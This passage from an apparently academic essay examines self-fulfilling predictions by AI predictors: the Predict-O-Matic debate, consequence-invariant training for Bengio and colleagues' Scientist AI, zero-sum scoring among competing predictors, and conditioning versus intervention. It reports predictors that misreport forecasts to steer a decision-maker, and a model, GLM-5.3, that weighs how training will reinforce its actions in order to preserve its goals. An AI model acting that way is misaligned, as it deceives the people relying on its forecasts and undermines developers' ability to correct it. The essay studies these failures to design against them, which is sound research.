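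All these environments were tiny, and Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity for influence into each of them, so we can't infer from the results how often such opportunities arise in practice. The results do show that a designer needs to know more than the loss function to work out what a predictor will learn to do.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" set off a discussion about whether a powerful prediction machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies even if nobody selected it for making them. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) answered that it would not by default, because machine learning systems look for patterns in data about themselves as they would in any other data. The machine's model of the world might contain an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but nothing would identify that object as the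 machine itself.

Maxwell added that a machine can't take account of its answer before it has one. He compared the machine with a famous stock analyst who believes that a company is overvalued. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overvalued a month later. She therefore looks for a column that would still be right after people had read it. A machine that simply turns input data into a prediction doesn't perform this additional search.

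Demski replied that a machine could learn to predict its own output fairly well without knowing it exactly. He also described how a machine and its user might arrive at a self-consistent answer, or prophecy, without either of them searching for one. Suppose the user often asks the machine what he will do next, and tends to follow its predictions when he understands them. His behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and the predictions that work best as suggestions come to dominate.

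Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced the disagreement to the training data. He accepted that the machine would behave as Maxwell expected if it trained on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, because its answers can't affect the outcomes it is graded on. If it instead predicts future events and is graded after they happen, training would favour versions that take account of their own influence. He thought, for example, that an algorithm that randomly changes itself in proportion to its error would end up looking for self-consistent answers. But in the fundraising appeal, such an algorithm might favour a report of 1 over the honest report of 0.667, because it changes least where its losses are lowest, and they are lower at 1.

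Vanessa Kosoy's example in the same discussion shows that influence can also build up without any reward for it. A machine predicts A or B each round. If it predicts A, then A happens 99 percent of the time, and if it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine's model wrongly treats its predictions as having no effect, so the machine estimates how often B occurs and predicts B that often. If it predicts B in half of the rounds, B occurs in 50.5 percent of them, so its estimate rises, and it eventually predicts B every time. In terms of the reaction function, the frequency of B is x + 0.01(1 − x) when the machine predicts it with frequency x. The only self-consistent value is x = 1, where the prediction is always right, and the machine reaches it by the same process as repeated retraining.

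Maxwell offered a prize for an explanation of how his machine could go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won it with this example. Suppose the machine's model of the world somehow includes the rule that the metal box on your desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The box is the machine itself, but the model doesn't include that fact. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a hundred years, and how carefully you protect them depends on the answer. The machine predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because insecure digital records mean more paper and therefore more paperclips. The machine gives that answer because it is correct.

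This machine has no preference for paperclips. Its belief about the box is accurate only because it holds that belief. A different belief would have led to a different answer and been equally accurate. A purely honest system with certain beliefs about its own future answers can therefore steer outcomes as if it had a goal.

In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell conceded that a machine could reach self-consistent answers without any notion of itself. A belief that some predictor is always right is enough. A machine that builds forecasts as stories, and revises them until they are plausible, will reject any story in which that predictor makes a mistake. The same happens if the machine follows many possible stories at once and discards the improbable ones. Self-simulation could have a similar effect. If a machine simulates itself, and the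 copy simulates another copy, the chain has to stop somewhere, perhaps because a copy runs out of computing power. Each layer above then predicts how the world would react to the answer from the layer below. With the newspaper's readers, an answer of 0.3 at the bottom rises to 0.41, 0.487 and 0.541 over the next three layers, approaching 0.667.

None of these processes selects for a lower loss, so they don't explain why a predictor would report 1. Explaining that requires a process that compares answers by the scores they would earn, either in training or inside the model.

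In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report on a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In standard tests that mentioned neither training nor future models, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that training might reinforce what it was about to do, and took this into account when it decided how to act. It appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the researchers warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess, based on many transcripts, is that it grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the model by having it attempt tasks in simulated workspaces. That is very different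 from fitting probabilities to a fixed set of records, where an answer that departs from the best estimate can only raise the expected loss. So the finding shows that a model can know enough to reason this way, but not that training for accuracy alone would give a predictor any reason to do so.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to keep training from favouring outcomes in these ways by requiring consequence-invariance. In their informal version, the loss, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing checkpoints may not reward or penalise a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause, are predicted to cause, or would ideally cause. This forbids the developer's trial in different towns, and she may compare checkpoints only on measurements from the fixed dataset.

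The predictor can still learn about consequences. It may be trained to answer how likely the appeal is to succeed if the paper publishes 1, with a penalty for any answer other than the posterior, which is 0.9 if the evidence establishes f. The target is 0.9 because the evidence supports it, regardless of whether anyone wants the appeal to succeed or how low the loss from actually publishing 1 would be.

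Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version based on relabelling the future. If someone will toss a fair coin next year, we could swap every possible world in which it lands heads with the matching world in which it lands tails, along with everything that follows from the toss. Such a swap, written σ, is a consequence shuffle if it leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. If x and y are statements, σx and σy describe the corresponding events after the swap.

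- A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle and every pair of queries it can answer.
- A training objective is consequence-invariant if it always gives a predictor and its shuffled version the same loss.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if each update is exactly as probable as the corresponding update between the shuffled predictors.

The exact posterior passes the test for predictors. By the definition of conditional probability, and because a shuffle doesn't affect the past records in Dₙ,

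Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).

A shuffle also preserves the prior, so the right-hand side equals P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ), which is Pₙ(y | x). An objective that rewards consequences fails the test because it can't treat predictors and their shuffled versions alike. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but one gets a better grade because releasing its answers makes heads more likely. If we exchange heads and tails, the other should get the better grade.

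Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process, not to every predictor it produces. A half-trained network will almost certainly fail the test for predictors because its mistakes are lopsided. The requirement is meant to exclude training that pushes those mistakes in a useful direction.

They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the system announces for that move, as long as the announced probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Any announcement in that range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system makes. The system could bring the marker to +10 by announcing 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right, and every forecast would still be perfectly calibrated.

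Now take the shuffle that exchanges left and right. It flips the random numbers that drive the marker, and replaces each announced probability q with 1 − q. If every pattern of announcements is equally likely under the prior, this exchange preserves the prior, and an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z).

An invariant predictor must announce 0.5 at zero, and if it announces 0.75 at −5, it must announce 0.25 at +5. The system that steers towards +10 is not invariant, because it announces 0.75 at both points. In an invariant predictor, any pull towards a point on one side of zero must come with an equal pull towards its mirror image on the other.

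This still leaves some freedom to steer. A predictor could announce 0.75 everywhere to the left of zero and 0.25 everywhere to the right, which satisfies the equation and keeps bringing the marker back to zero. Bengio and colleagues accept that a target is unprotected if the symmetry leaves it in place. More symmetries give more protection. In their second example, the positions form a ring and the marker starts at a random one, so shuffles can turn any position into any other, and an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them. But a real harm may have few exact counterparts among the other possible futures. Bengio and colleagues ask whether it has enough of them and whether the query language can describe them, but they do not analyse either question.

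The other limitation, given in a footnote, matters more for the question of choice. The mirror argument works only because the prior treats all patterns of announcements alike. Suppose the prior were instead certain that the system will steer the marker to +10. Exchanging left and right would then change the prior, so it would not count as a shuffle. The posterior would predict the steering announcements and the marker's movement to +10, and it would still be consequence-invariant, because the posterior always is. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

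Bunthut's machine had the same weakness. Its belief about the box determined which answer it selected, so its training need not have rewarded paperclips. Consequence-invariance rules out training that adds a preference among outcomes, but it doesn't rule out a preference already present in the prior over the system's own reports. Bengio and colleagues ask for a neutral prior, and they leave the choice among self-consistent answers to the scaffold, so that Q's expectations about its own reports need not determine the answer.

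The requirement also applies to one training run at a time. A later run may use a larger dataset that includes the results of deployed answers as ordinary observations. If those records omit what the system announced, successive predictors could settle on a bank run, as they did under repeated retraining, even though no single training run rewarded that outcome. If the records include the announcements, a later predictor at least has a chance to learn how depositors react to them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule is an open question.

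### Making predictors compete

Hudson accepts that predictors may maximise their scores, and changes how they are scored. In his setting, a decision-maker asks a predictor what would happen under each action open to her, then picks one. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through her choice of action, the forecast for a given action doesn't change what happens under that action. But the predictor can still influence which action she picks.

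Hudson takes an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. One action has a 0.5 chance of a good outcome and the other a 0.25 chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened under the chosen action. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 0.2 chance of success but is honest about the worse one, she takes the worse one. The predictor's expected score then rises to −0.56, because the outcome of the worse action is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single predictor advises someone who always takes the action that looks best.

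With two or more predictors, Hudson gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. An easier outcome then raises everyone's score equally, and the gain cancels out. Suppose two predictors both tell the lie about the better action, so each gets zero after the subtraction. If one switches to the truth, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, she takes the better action. Before the subtraction, the honest predictor's expected score is −0.69 and the liar's is −0.92, so the honest predictor gets 0.22 after it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes her preferred action and all the forecasts for it are honest. He also proves that only zero-sum competition achieves this. In his experiments in a toy environment, training with the zero-sum objective prevented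 manipulation and removed manipulation that models had already learned.

The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium, and that the decision-maker sticks to her rule for combining forecasts even when they conflict. She can average two forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, if her preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more predictors, averaging still works if the predictors can collaborate or if she is willing to choose her action partly at random. Forecasts for actions she doesn't take may remain wrong, because they are never checked against an outcome. If she instead picked an action the predictors disagree about whenever there was one, honesty would be optimal for every action, but this rule depends heavily on all the predictors knowing the true probabilities.

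Competition would not help the newspaper if it still asked for a single figure. Suppose predictors A and B both report 0.667, and the paper publishes only A's figure. If A switches to 1, the chance of success rises to 0.9. A's expected loss is then 0.100 and B's is 0.144, so A wins by moving the chance of success away from B's forecast. Hudson's method avoids this by asking for a forecast conditional on each response. That is practical for a minister with three options, but much less so for a newspaper whose thousands of readers each decide how much to give.

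## Three ways to ask what a different answer would bring about

Hudson's decision-maker, the guardrail in the Scientist AI scaffold and anyone looking for a self-consistent report all need an estimate of what would happen if the predictor gave a different answer. We can suppose a different answer in three ways: condition on it, as in evidential decision theory; intervene to set it from outside, as in causal decision theory; or suppose that the predictor's own computation returns it, as in functional decision theory. Conditioning and intervening can give different numbers even when nobody reads the answer.

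### A warning sign and an unread report

In 100 typical weeks, a pump at a waterworks vibrates in 20 and breaks down in 16 of those. It also breaks down in 8 of the other 80. Every Monday a predictor reads the vibration sensor and logs the probability that the pump will break down that week, which is 0.8 if it is vibrating and 0.1 if it isn't. Nobody opens the log until years later, so the reports can't affect the pump.

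An engineer later gets the log and a list of the breakdowns, but not the sensor data. She wants to know how the chance of a breakdown depends on the report. If she conditions, she looks at the 20 weeks with a report of 0.8 and finds 16 breakdowns, then looks at the 80 weeks with a report of 0.1 and finds 8. So

P(breakdown | report = 0.8) = 0.8 and P(breakdown | report = 0.1) = 0.1.

If she mistakes these figures for the reaction function, both reports look self-fulfilling, as both forecasts did for the bank. She might conclude that the predictor should write 0.1 every week to protect the pump. This is the same mistake as giving up smoking because smoking is evidence of a lesion.

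If she intervenes, she imagines that someone overwrites the log entry with a figure q. This has no effect on the vibration, which keeps its chance of 0.2. Writing do(report = q) for the intervention, she gets

P(breakdown | do(report = q)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

The result is the same for every q, including figures such as 0.5 that the predictor never writes. So 0.24 is the only self-consistent report for someone who can't see the sensor. If she could see it, she would know that the chance in a vibrating week is 0.8, whatever figure is in the log.

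Conditioning is still the right method for working out what a report is evidence of. For example, a mechanic who finds an old entry of 0.8 should infer that the pump was vibrating that week, and 0.8 is then the right probability of a breakdown. The engineer, however, wants to know what effects the report has.

When reports have effects, conditioning can get even the direction of those effects wrong. Suppose mechanics read the log every Monday and service the pump if the figure is 0.5 or higher, which halves the chance of a breakdown. The predictor still writes 0.8 and 0.1.

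| | Condition on 0.8 | Condition on 0.1 | Set to 0.8 | Set to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the log | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mechanics service the pump at 0.5 or above | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

When we condition on the report, 0.8 looks four times as dangerous as 0.1, because the predictor writes 0.8 only in bad weeks. When we intervene on the report instead, we find that writing 0.8 halves the risk. A scaffold that used the conditional figures to pick the safer report would suppress the warnings that protect the pump.

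### Models that take their own outputs as evidence

The engineer's mistake also occurs inside AI systems. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Developers can turn such a model into an agent by letting it carry out the actions it predicts. Its past actions then become part of the series it predicts from.

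In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and the other contains a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Nobody tells the model where the prize is, so it picks each box with a probability of one half. But in the records, whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was there. So once the model has picked box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. The same would happen if it picked box 2. The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden common cause of the expert's choice and the outcome, like the vibration of the pump.

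Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert in the records pulls the best lever with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. Suppose a model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary lever as on the best one, so the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, should fall to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own pull as an expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model is more confident that lever 3 is the best after losing on it than it was before pulling it.

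The paper shows three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The model settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs with conditioning. With intervention, it tried more levers at first and favoured the best one by the end of every run.

Ortega and colleagues think language models can delude themselves in the same way, because the text a model continues includes its own earlier sentences. The effect is small if the rest of the conversation reveals the hidden facts, but can be large otherwise. They warn that if a model's text ends up in later training data, the later model will treat the earlier model's errors as confirming evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, by Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, describes a related problem in which a model's implicit prediction of its own behaviour acts as the confounder.

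Intervention avoids these errors, but it requires knowing what causes what, whereas conditioning requires only the recorded frequencies. In the box example, the expert looks for a prize that is already in place. If someone had instead put the prize in whichever box the expert chose, setting the choice would determine where the prize is, but the records of choices and prizes would be identical. Similarly, the engineer's log fits a second theory, on which nervous mechanics secretly read the reports and damage the pump whenever they see 0.8. On that theory, the interventional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, not 0.24. She couldn't find out which theory is true from more years of the same records.

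### Setting the deployed answer by intervention

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues adopt the interventional reading for the answers that the scaffold releases. They require developers to train the predictor Q to answer queries of the form

Q(y | x, do(deployed answer = q)),

with y as the statement and x as its context. A second part of the requirement concerns training. When developers simulate the effects of a deployed answer and use the results to update Q, no signal may flow back into Q through that answer.

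Suppose the simulation runs from a report to the mechanics' response and then to the pump. If it predicts too many breakdowns, this rule allows training to correct Q's estimate of how well the mechanics repair pumps, but not to adjust the report to make the breakdowns easier to predict. In the fundraising example, the rule forbids the calculation that pushed the newspaper's report up to 1, because that calculation ran through the readers' reaction.

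The same device appears in the training method of Ortega and colleagues. A model picks an action, and an expert then reveals what she would have done. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, and no gradient passes through the model's own action. This way, the model learns to imitate the expert while treating its own past actions as interventions.

A network has to be trained to treat do(...) as an intervention. Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on interventional statements generated from small parts of causal models, and on results from toy situations set up so that a prediction affects the outcome. The criterion is that adding do(...) to a query may change Q's probabilities for events after the intervention but not for events before it. For instance, setting last Monday's report to 0.8 must not make it more likely that the pump was vibrating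 the day before.

However, the definition only guarantees that "the past" includes the training data and whatever might have influenced them. A vibration that starts after the developers have collected their data may not count as part of the past. In that case, Q's causal model has to provide the protection by placing the vibration before the report. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their formal query language does not yet include do(...) statements, and they leave adding them to later work.

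Soares and Fallenstein point out that any intervention requires someone to specify what to intervene on, which can be difficult. Many transistors jointly produce an agent's action, and treating that action as a single variable leaves out side effects, such as a computer overheating because one option takes longer to compute. A deployed answer is easier to intervene on because it is a number that the scaffold writes in a known place. A long computation could still overheat the machine, but that seldom matters to a question about pumps or banks.

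According to Heitzig, conditioning and intervening differ only if the predictor models the process that generates its own report. If it treats hypothetical reports as numbers supplied from outside, the two give the same result. The engineer would get 0.24 either way if she believed somebody drew the log entries in a lottery. But a capable predictor with data on AI systems may well learn how its reports come about, so relying on its ignorance would be risky.

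I don't think this requirement commits the predictor to causal decision theory. Q can answer two different queries, one about the probability of a breakdown given a report of 0.8 and the other about the probability if someone sets the report to 0.8. The person who writes the scaffold has to decide which of the two to use for selecting a report before the predictor receives the query. Causal and evidential theorists would disagree about that decision.

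### Reports that nobody has tried

Fornasiere and colleagues give an informal version of the same idea in their March 2026 overview of the Scientist AI. During training, the developers would tell the system that it may well give a different answer, and ask for the probability of an event "if you were to output q as the answer to this query". They would repeat the question for different values of q. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these counterfactual questions remains an open problem.

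One reason is that only the report actually made is ever followed by an outcome. Heitzig asks how anyone should then estimate the reaction function for other reports. A predictor that always forecast 0.95 for the bank had the same problem, since it had no data on what a forecast of 0.05 would do. Most interventional probabilities can't be checked against results the way an ordinary forecaster's probabilities can.

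The waterworks could run an experiment in which, one week out of ten, a program enters 0.8 or 0.1 at random instead of using the sensor. The entries from those weeks would not depend on the vibration, so any difference between the breakdown rates would have to come from the entries themselves. If the mechanics respond as in the table, about 12 percent of the weeks with a random 0.8 would end in a breakdown, and about 24 percent of those with a random 0.1. But the waterworks would sometimes tell its mechanics that a shaking pump was safe. At a bank, such an experiment would do much more harm.

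Demski and Garrabrant discuss the same method for agents, under the name epsilon-exploration. The agent takes each available action with some small probability, so that it learns from experience what each one leads to. They point out that this shows only what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably. Suppose someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A random theft might do her little harm, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but a settled disposition to steal would keep her from being hired. Depositors might likewise ignore a single strange forecast, but withdraw their money if such forecasts became normal.

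Bengio and colleagues rely instead on what a predictor can learn from other cases. They require every future event in the model to share its causal mechanism with some past event. The predictor could then estimate how depositors would react to an untried figure from how people reacted to earlier forecasts by economists and rating agencies. The estimate will be poor, though, if depositors trust the new system much more than they trusted the economists and the data don't show how trust affects withdrawals.

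Ortega and colleagues found a related obstacle in training from a fixed dataset. Their own method needs an expert who can say what she would have done after the model's action. Developers can't supply that signal if they have only recordings of her past behaviour and she acted on information that the recordings leave out. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would not be enough. They conclude that the learner needs causal models that include hypotheses about the hidden information, and they treat how to build such a learner as an open problem. The Scientist AI is meant to propose hidden causes of this kind, so the design at least addresses the right difficulty, though whether it would propose the right causes is an empirical question.

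### Supposing that the program returns something else

In a week when the pump vibrates, the predictor's code, its weights and the sensor reading determine that it returns 0.8. Someone who knows all three also knows that it can't return 0.1. To suppose that it does, she has to give up something she knows. If she gives up the sensor reading, she is conditioning, and will infer that the pump is probably fine. If she gives up the link between the program and the log entry, she is intervening. If she keeps the reading and the link but gives up a fact about what the code computes, she is using a logical counterfactual.

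Standard probability theory doesn't define a conditional probability when the condition is certainly false, because the ratio becomes 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant note that any reasoner who knows its own behaviour faces this problem when it tries to evaluate the actions it won't take.

Even when a little uncertainty makes the ratio defined, the result may not be sensible. Suppose the predictor returns 0.5 only after a power surge, and power surges also wreck pumps. A breakdown is then very likely given a report of 0.5, even though writing 0.5 in a log doesn't cause one. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the best available action only if cosmic rays had struck its circuits. Given that it takes that action, it is damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so it may rank the best action below a worse one.

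Other researchers have tried to replace conditional probabilities with proofs, which can produce absurd results. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and that of its environment, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

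Demski and Garrabrant's argument uses the statement S, "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.
2. It then gets 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
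4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this by going through the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.

So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five-dollar bill. It concludes that taking the ten would get it nothing, and it never discovers the error because it never takes the ten. A different agent, which acts on the first proof it finds that gives a value for each option, would take the ten if it tried short proofs first. But misleading proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the agent's surroundings become harder to predict.

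Soares and Fallenstein give an example that fits a predictor answering questions about pumps better than a choice between bills does. A program always outputs "Low". "High" would pay 3, "Med" would pay 2 and "Low" pays 1. An evaluator looks for the program's best option by searching for proofs of what each output would lead to. Because the program provably never outputs "Med", the evaluator can prove that outputting "Med" would pay 3, and it may therefore recommend "Med". Soares and Fallenstein wonder how complex a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what its best option is, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

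A trained network with fixed weights is a lot like that program, because its answer to each query is already a mathematical fact. The evaluator therefore learns nothing from a proof about what would follow from a different answer. Intervention avoids this problem because it doesn't change the mathematics. The program still returns 0.8, and we suppose only that the log contains 0.1.

Schwarz questions whether anyone needs the impossible supposition. He suggests that an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option. Such agents could exist, so nothing absurd follows. In the waterworks case, we could suppose that the installed network is of a kind that returns 0.1 when the pump vibrates, since many possible networks do.

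This removes the contradiction, but we still have to say what else would be different. A network might return 0.1 because its developers trained it on records of sturdier pumps. If we imagine that network, and its developers used records of our own pump, we will infer that our pump is sturdy too, so we are again treating the report as evidence. Or we might imagine the installed network with one faulty weight. The fault is not evidence about the pump, so the result is much the same as intervening. Schwarz's proposal makes the supposition possible but doesn't specify which of these networks to imagine.

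He has two further objections to the impossible version. First, an agent that supposes something false about a program presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. The agent's probabilities then no longer obey the laws of probability. Second, it is unclear how far the supposition extends. If the program returned 0.1 for this Monday's reading, what would it return for a slightly different reading next Monday? An intervention changes one entry on one day, whereas a supposition about the program may affect every use of it. Soares and Fallenstein ask similar questions about which laws of logic would fail, and concede that the questions may not be meaningful.

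### Can a predictor predict its own answer?

Conditioning on a report also requires a probability that the predictor will give it. Some philosophers doubt that someone who is still deciding can assign probabilities to her own options. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* gives the example of a diner who will have either red or white wine tonight. She may now have a probability for choosing white, but on the view Hájek rejects, she can't rationally keep one once she starts to deliberate. Liu and Price trace this view to Wolfgang Spohn's work in 1977 and to Isaac Levi, who gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". They list Joyce among those who think the case for the view is weak or the view is plainly false.

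One argument for the view concerns bets. Philosophers often measure a person's credence by the price she would pay for a ticket that pays out if she is right. Suppose the diner likes both wines equally, and someone offers her a ticket that costs $9 and pays $10 if she drinks white. She buys the ticket and orders white. This doesn't show that she was 90 percent confident beforehand, since she could make the ticket pay. But the example may show only that bets are a bad measure of this sort of belief, not that she has none.

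In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi says that critics have overstated his position. He and Spohn claim that probabilities for one's own options are of no use in deliberation. They think these probabilities are contradictory only if one adds further assumptions. The diner chooses a wine by comparing how much she would enjoy each one, and her probability of ordering white plays no part in the comparison.

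Hájek answers various arguments against assigning probabilities to one's own choices while deliberating, including arguments about betting and agency, and proposes several theoretical uses for these probabilities. If the diner has no probability for ordering white, the usual ratio formula also gives her no probability for anything conditional on ordering it. Liu and Price defend the view that deliberators lack such probabilities by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. When the diner asks herself whether she will order white, she normally answers by considering whether to order it, rather than by studying herself as a waiter might.

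Levi's claim about usefulness fits the scaffold well, because a scaffold that uses interventional queries can ignore the probability of its own choice. To check whether a report would be self-consistent, it needs the chance of the event if it releases that report. In the bank example, this was 0.05 for a report of 0.05, however likely the system was to release that figure. But before anyone knows the forecast, an insurer who asks how likely the bank is to fail does need the probability of each announcement, to compute a weighted average. Hájek is right that such probabilities are useful, but for forecasting the choice rather than making it.

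A predictor that simulates itself also risks a regress, since each copy would have to simulate another. This would be a serious problem if the predictor needed an exact prediction, but a record of past behaviour is enough to estimate a probability. The pump vibrates in 20 percent of weeks, and the predictor writes 0.8 in those weeks. Before the sensor reading arrives, it can therefore assign a probability of 0.2 to writing 0.8 next Monday, as an outside observer would.

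Bengio and colleagues build their query language in layers, which rules out one form of the regress. The first layer contains ordinary statements about the world, and each new layer adds statements about the deployed answers to queries from earlier layers. No query in the formal construction can therefore contain a statement about its own deployed answer, but depositors can still react to that answer.

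*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a weaker thesis than Levi's, that we can't always predict what an agent will do, even if we have full information about her and she doesn't choose at random. This seems right for predictors too. Someone could write a scaffold that has Q predict which figure the scaffold will release and then releases a different one. Q's prediction of that scaffold's next answer could not be both confident and correct, but Q could still predict what would happen to the pump under each figure.

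### What intervention leaves open

With intervention, an unread report no longer falsely appears to control the pump. Intervention also defines what would follow from reports the predictor would never make, without requiring anyone to suppose that a program computes something it doesn't. But the predictor needs a correct causal model, and for most reports no outcome will ever show whether that model was right.

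Intervention also does not determine which answer to give. For the pump, it shows that the two reports only appeared to be self-fulfilling. For the bank, both forecasts remain self-consistent because depositors really do react to them, so the scaffold still needs a rule for selecting one. An intervention changes only the figure that the scaffold releases, so it leaves out anything that depends on what the predictor computes, such as the output of a copy running elsewhere.

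## When the outcome depends on what the predictor computes, not on what it says

Software is easy to copy, so a copy of a predictor may already have answered the same question elsewhere. Suppose a regulator ran an identical copy of a predictor last night to estimate how likely a certain bank was to fail this year. If the copy's answer was 0.5 or more, the regulator restricted the bank's borrowing, and the chance of failure is now 0.95. If the answer was lower, the regulator did nothing, and the chance is 0.05. Today an analyst asks the predictor the same question and keeps the answer secret, so it has no effect on the bank. Neither she nor the predictor has access to the copy's answer.

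This invented case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the regulator's run replaces the forecaster and the predictor's only aim is accuracy.

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.3 to the copy having answered 0.5 or more. Intervening on today's report can't change what happened last night, so whatever figure we set, the chance of failure is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32.

A report of 0.32 is inaccurate, even though that reasoning seems to make it the only self-consistent one. If the predictor returns 0.32 today, its copy returned 0.32 last night, which is below 0.5, so the true chance of failure is 0.05. The report's expected squared error is 0.0475 + 0.27² = 0.12, about two and a half times that of an accurate report. Over a hundred such banks, the predictor would lead people to expect 32 failures, and about 5 would occur.

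If we treat the two answers as results of one computation, there are two consistent reports, 0.05 and 0.95. The predictor's copy will have computed the same number as the predictor, so either report would be right.

Both reports can be right even though the bank's situation is already settled, because each only has to be right if the predictor actually computes it. Chris_Leong's *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds* makes a related point about a gambler who hears from an infallible oracle whether he will win his next bet. The oracle's statement only has to be true of the bet he then places, not of the other bets he could have placed. If he would bet on the losing team after hearing that he'll win, and on the winning team after hearing that he'll lose, the oracle has to stay silent.

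### Disagreement about accuracy alone

A predictor that reasons causally intervenes on today's report, so it calculates the same chance of failure for every figure it could report. If it reasons evidentially, it conditions on the report. A report of 0.95 is strong evidence that the copy also reported 0.95, so the chance of failure changes with the figure. If it reasons functionally, it supposes that the computation itself returns 0.95, which changes last night's answer as well as today's. Functional and evidential reasoning give the same result here, but they give different results for the unread log at the waterworks, where a report of 0.8 was evidence that the pump was vibrating.

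| Way of supposing a different report | Unread pump log | Copied bank predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on it | Chance changes | Chance changes |
| Intervene on today's report | Chance stays the same | Chance stays the same |
| Suppose the computation returned it | Chance stays the same | Chance changes |

A causal reasoner that notices it is about to report 0.32 can infer that the copy did the same, lower its probability from 0.3 to 0, and intervene again to get 0.05. If it had started with 0.6 instead of 0.3, the same steps would have led to 0.95. So a causal reasoner that knows itself well enough also reaches a consistent report, but its starting point determines which one, and it never compares the two possible reports.

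An evidential or functional reasoner can compare 0.05 and 0.95, which are equally good under squared error. But suppose a restricted bank failed with a chance of 0.99. Expected squared error is lower when the outcome is more certain, as it was with the bank run, so a reasoner that minimised expected loss would report 0.99. A causal reasoner that had settled on 0.05 would stay there, since it would be sure that the copy's answer was low and that 0.99 was badly wrong. These two reasoners would give different reports even though both aim only for accuracy and neither cares what happens to the bank.

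Training may not determine which way a predictor reasons. Finnveden noted in the Predict-O-Matic debate that a fixed set of past records gives a model no reason to take its own influence into account. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that such records give it no reason to ignore that influence either, because they contain no case where its prediction should have had an effect but didn't. So what the model does after deployment depends on how it generalises. They consider training for a causal decision theory, which would ignore correlations with other predictors. But they think it would be extremely difficult to control which theory a model learns, and they aren't sure that decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

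### One release or the value of a function

The Scientist AI's scaffold looks for a report that Q would still endorse after an intervention on the deployed answer. "The deployed answer" could mean an event, such as the figure on the analyst's screen today, or the value of a function, which is the figure the system gives for this query whenever anyone asks.

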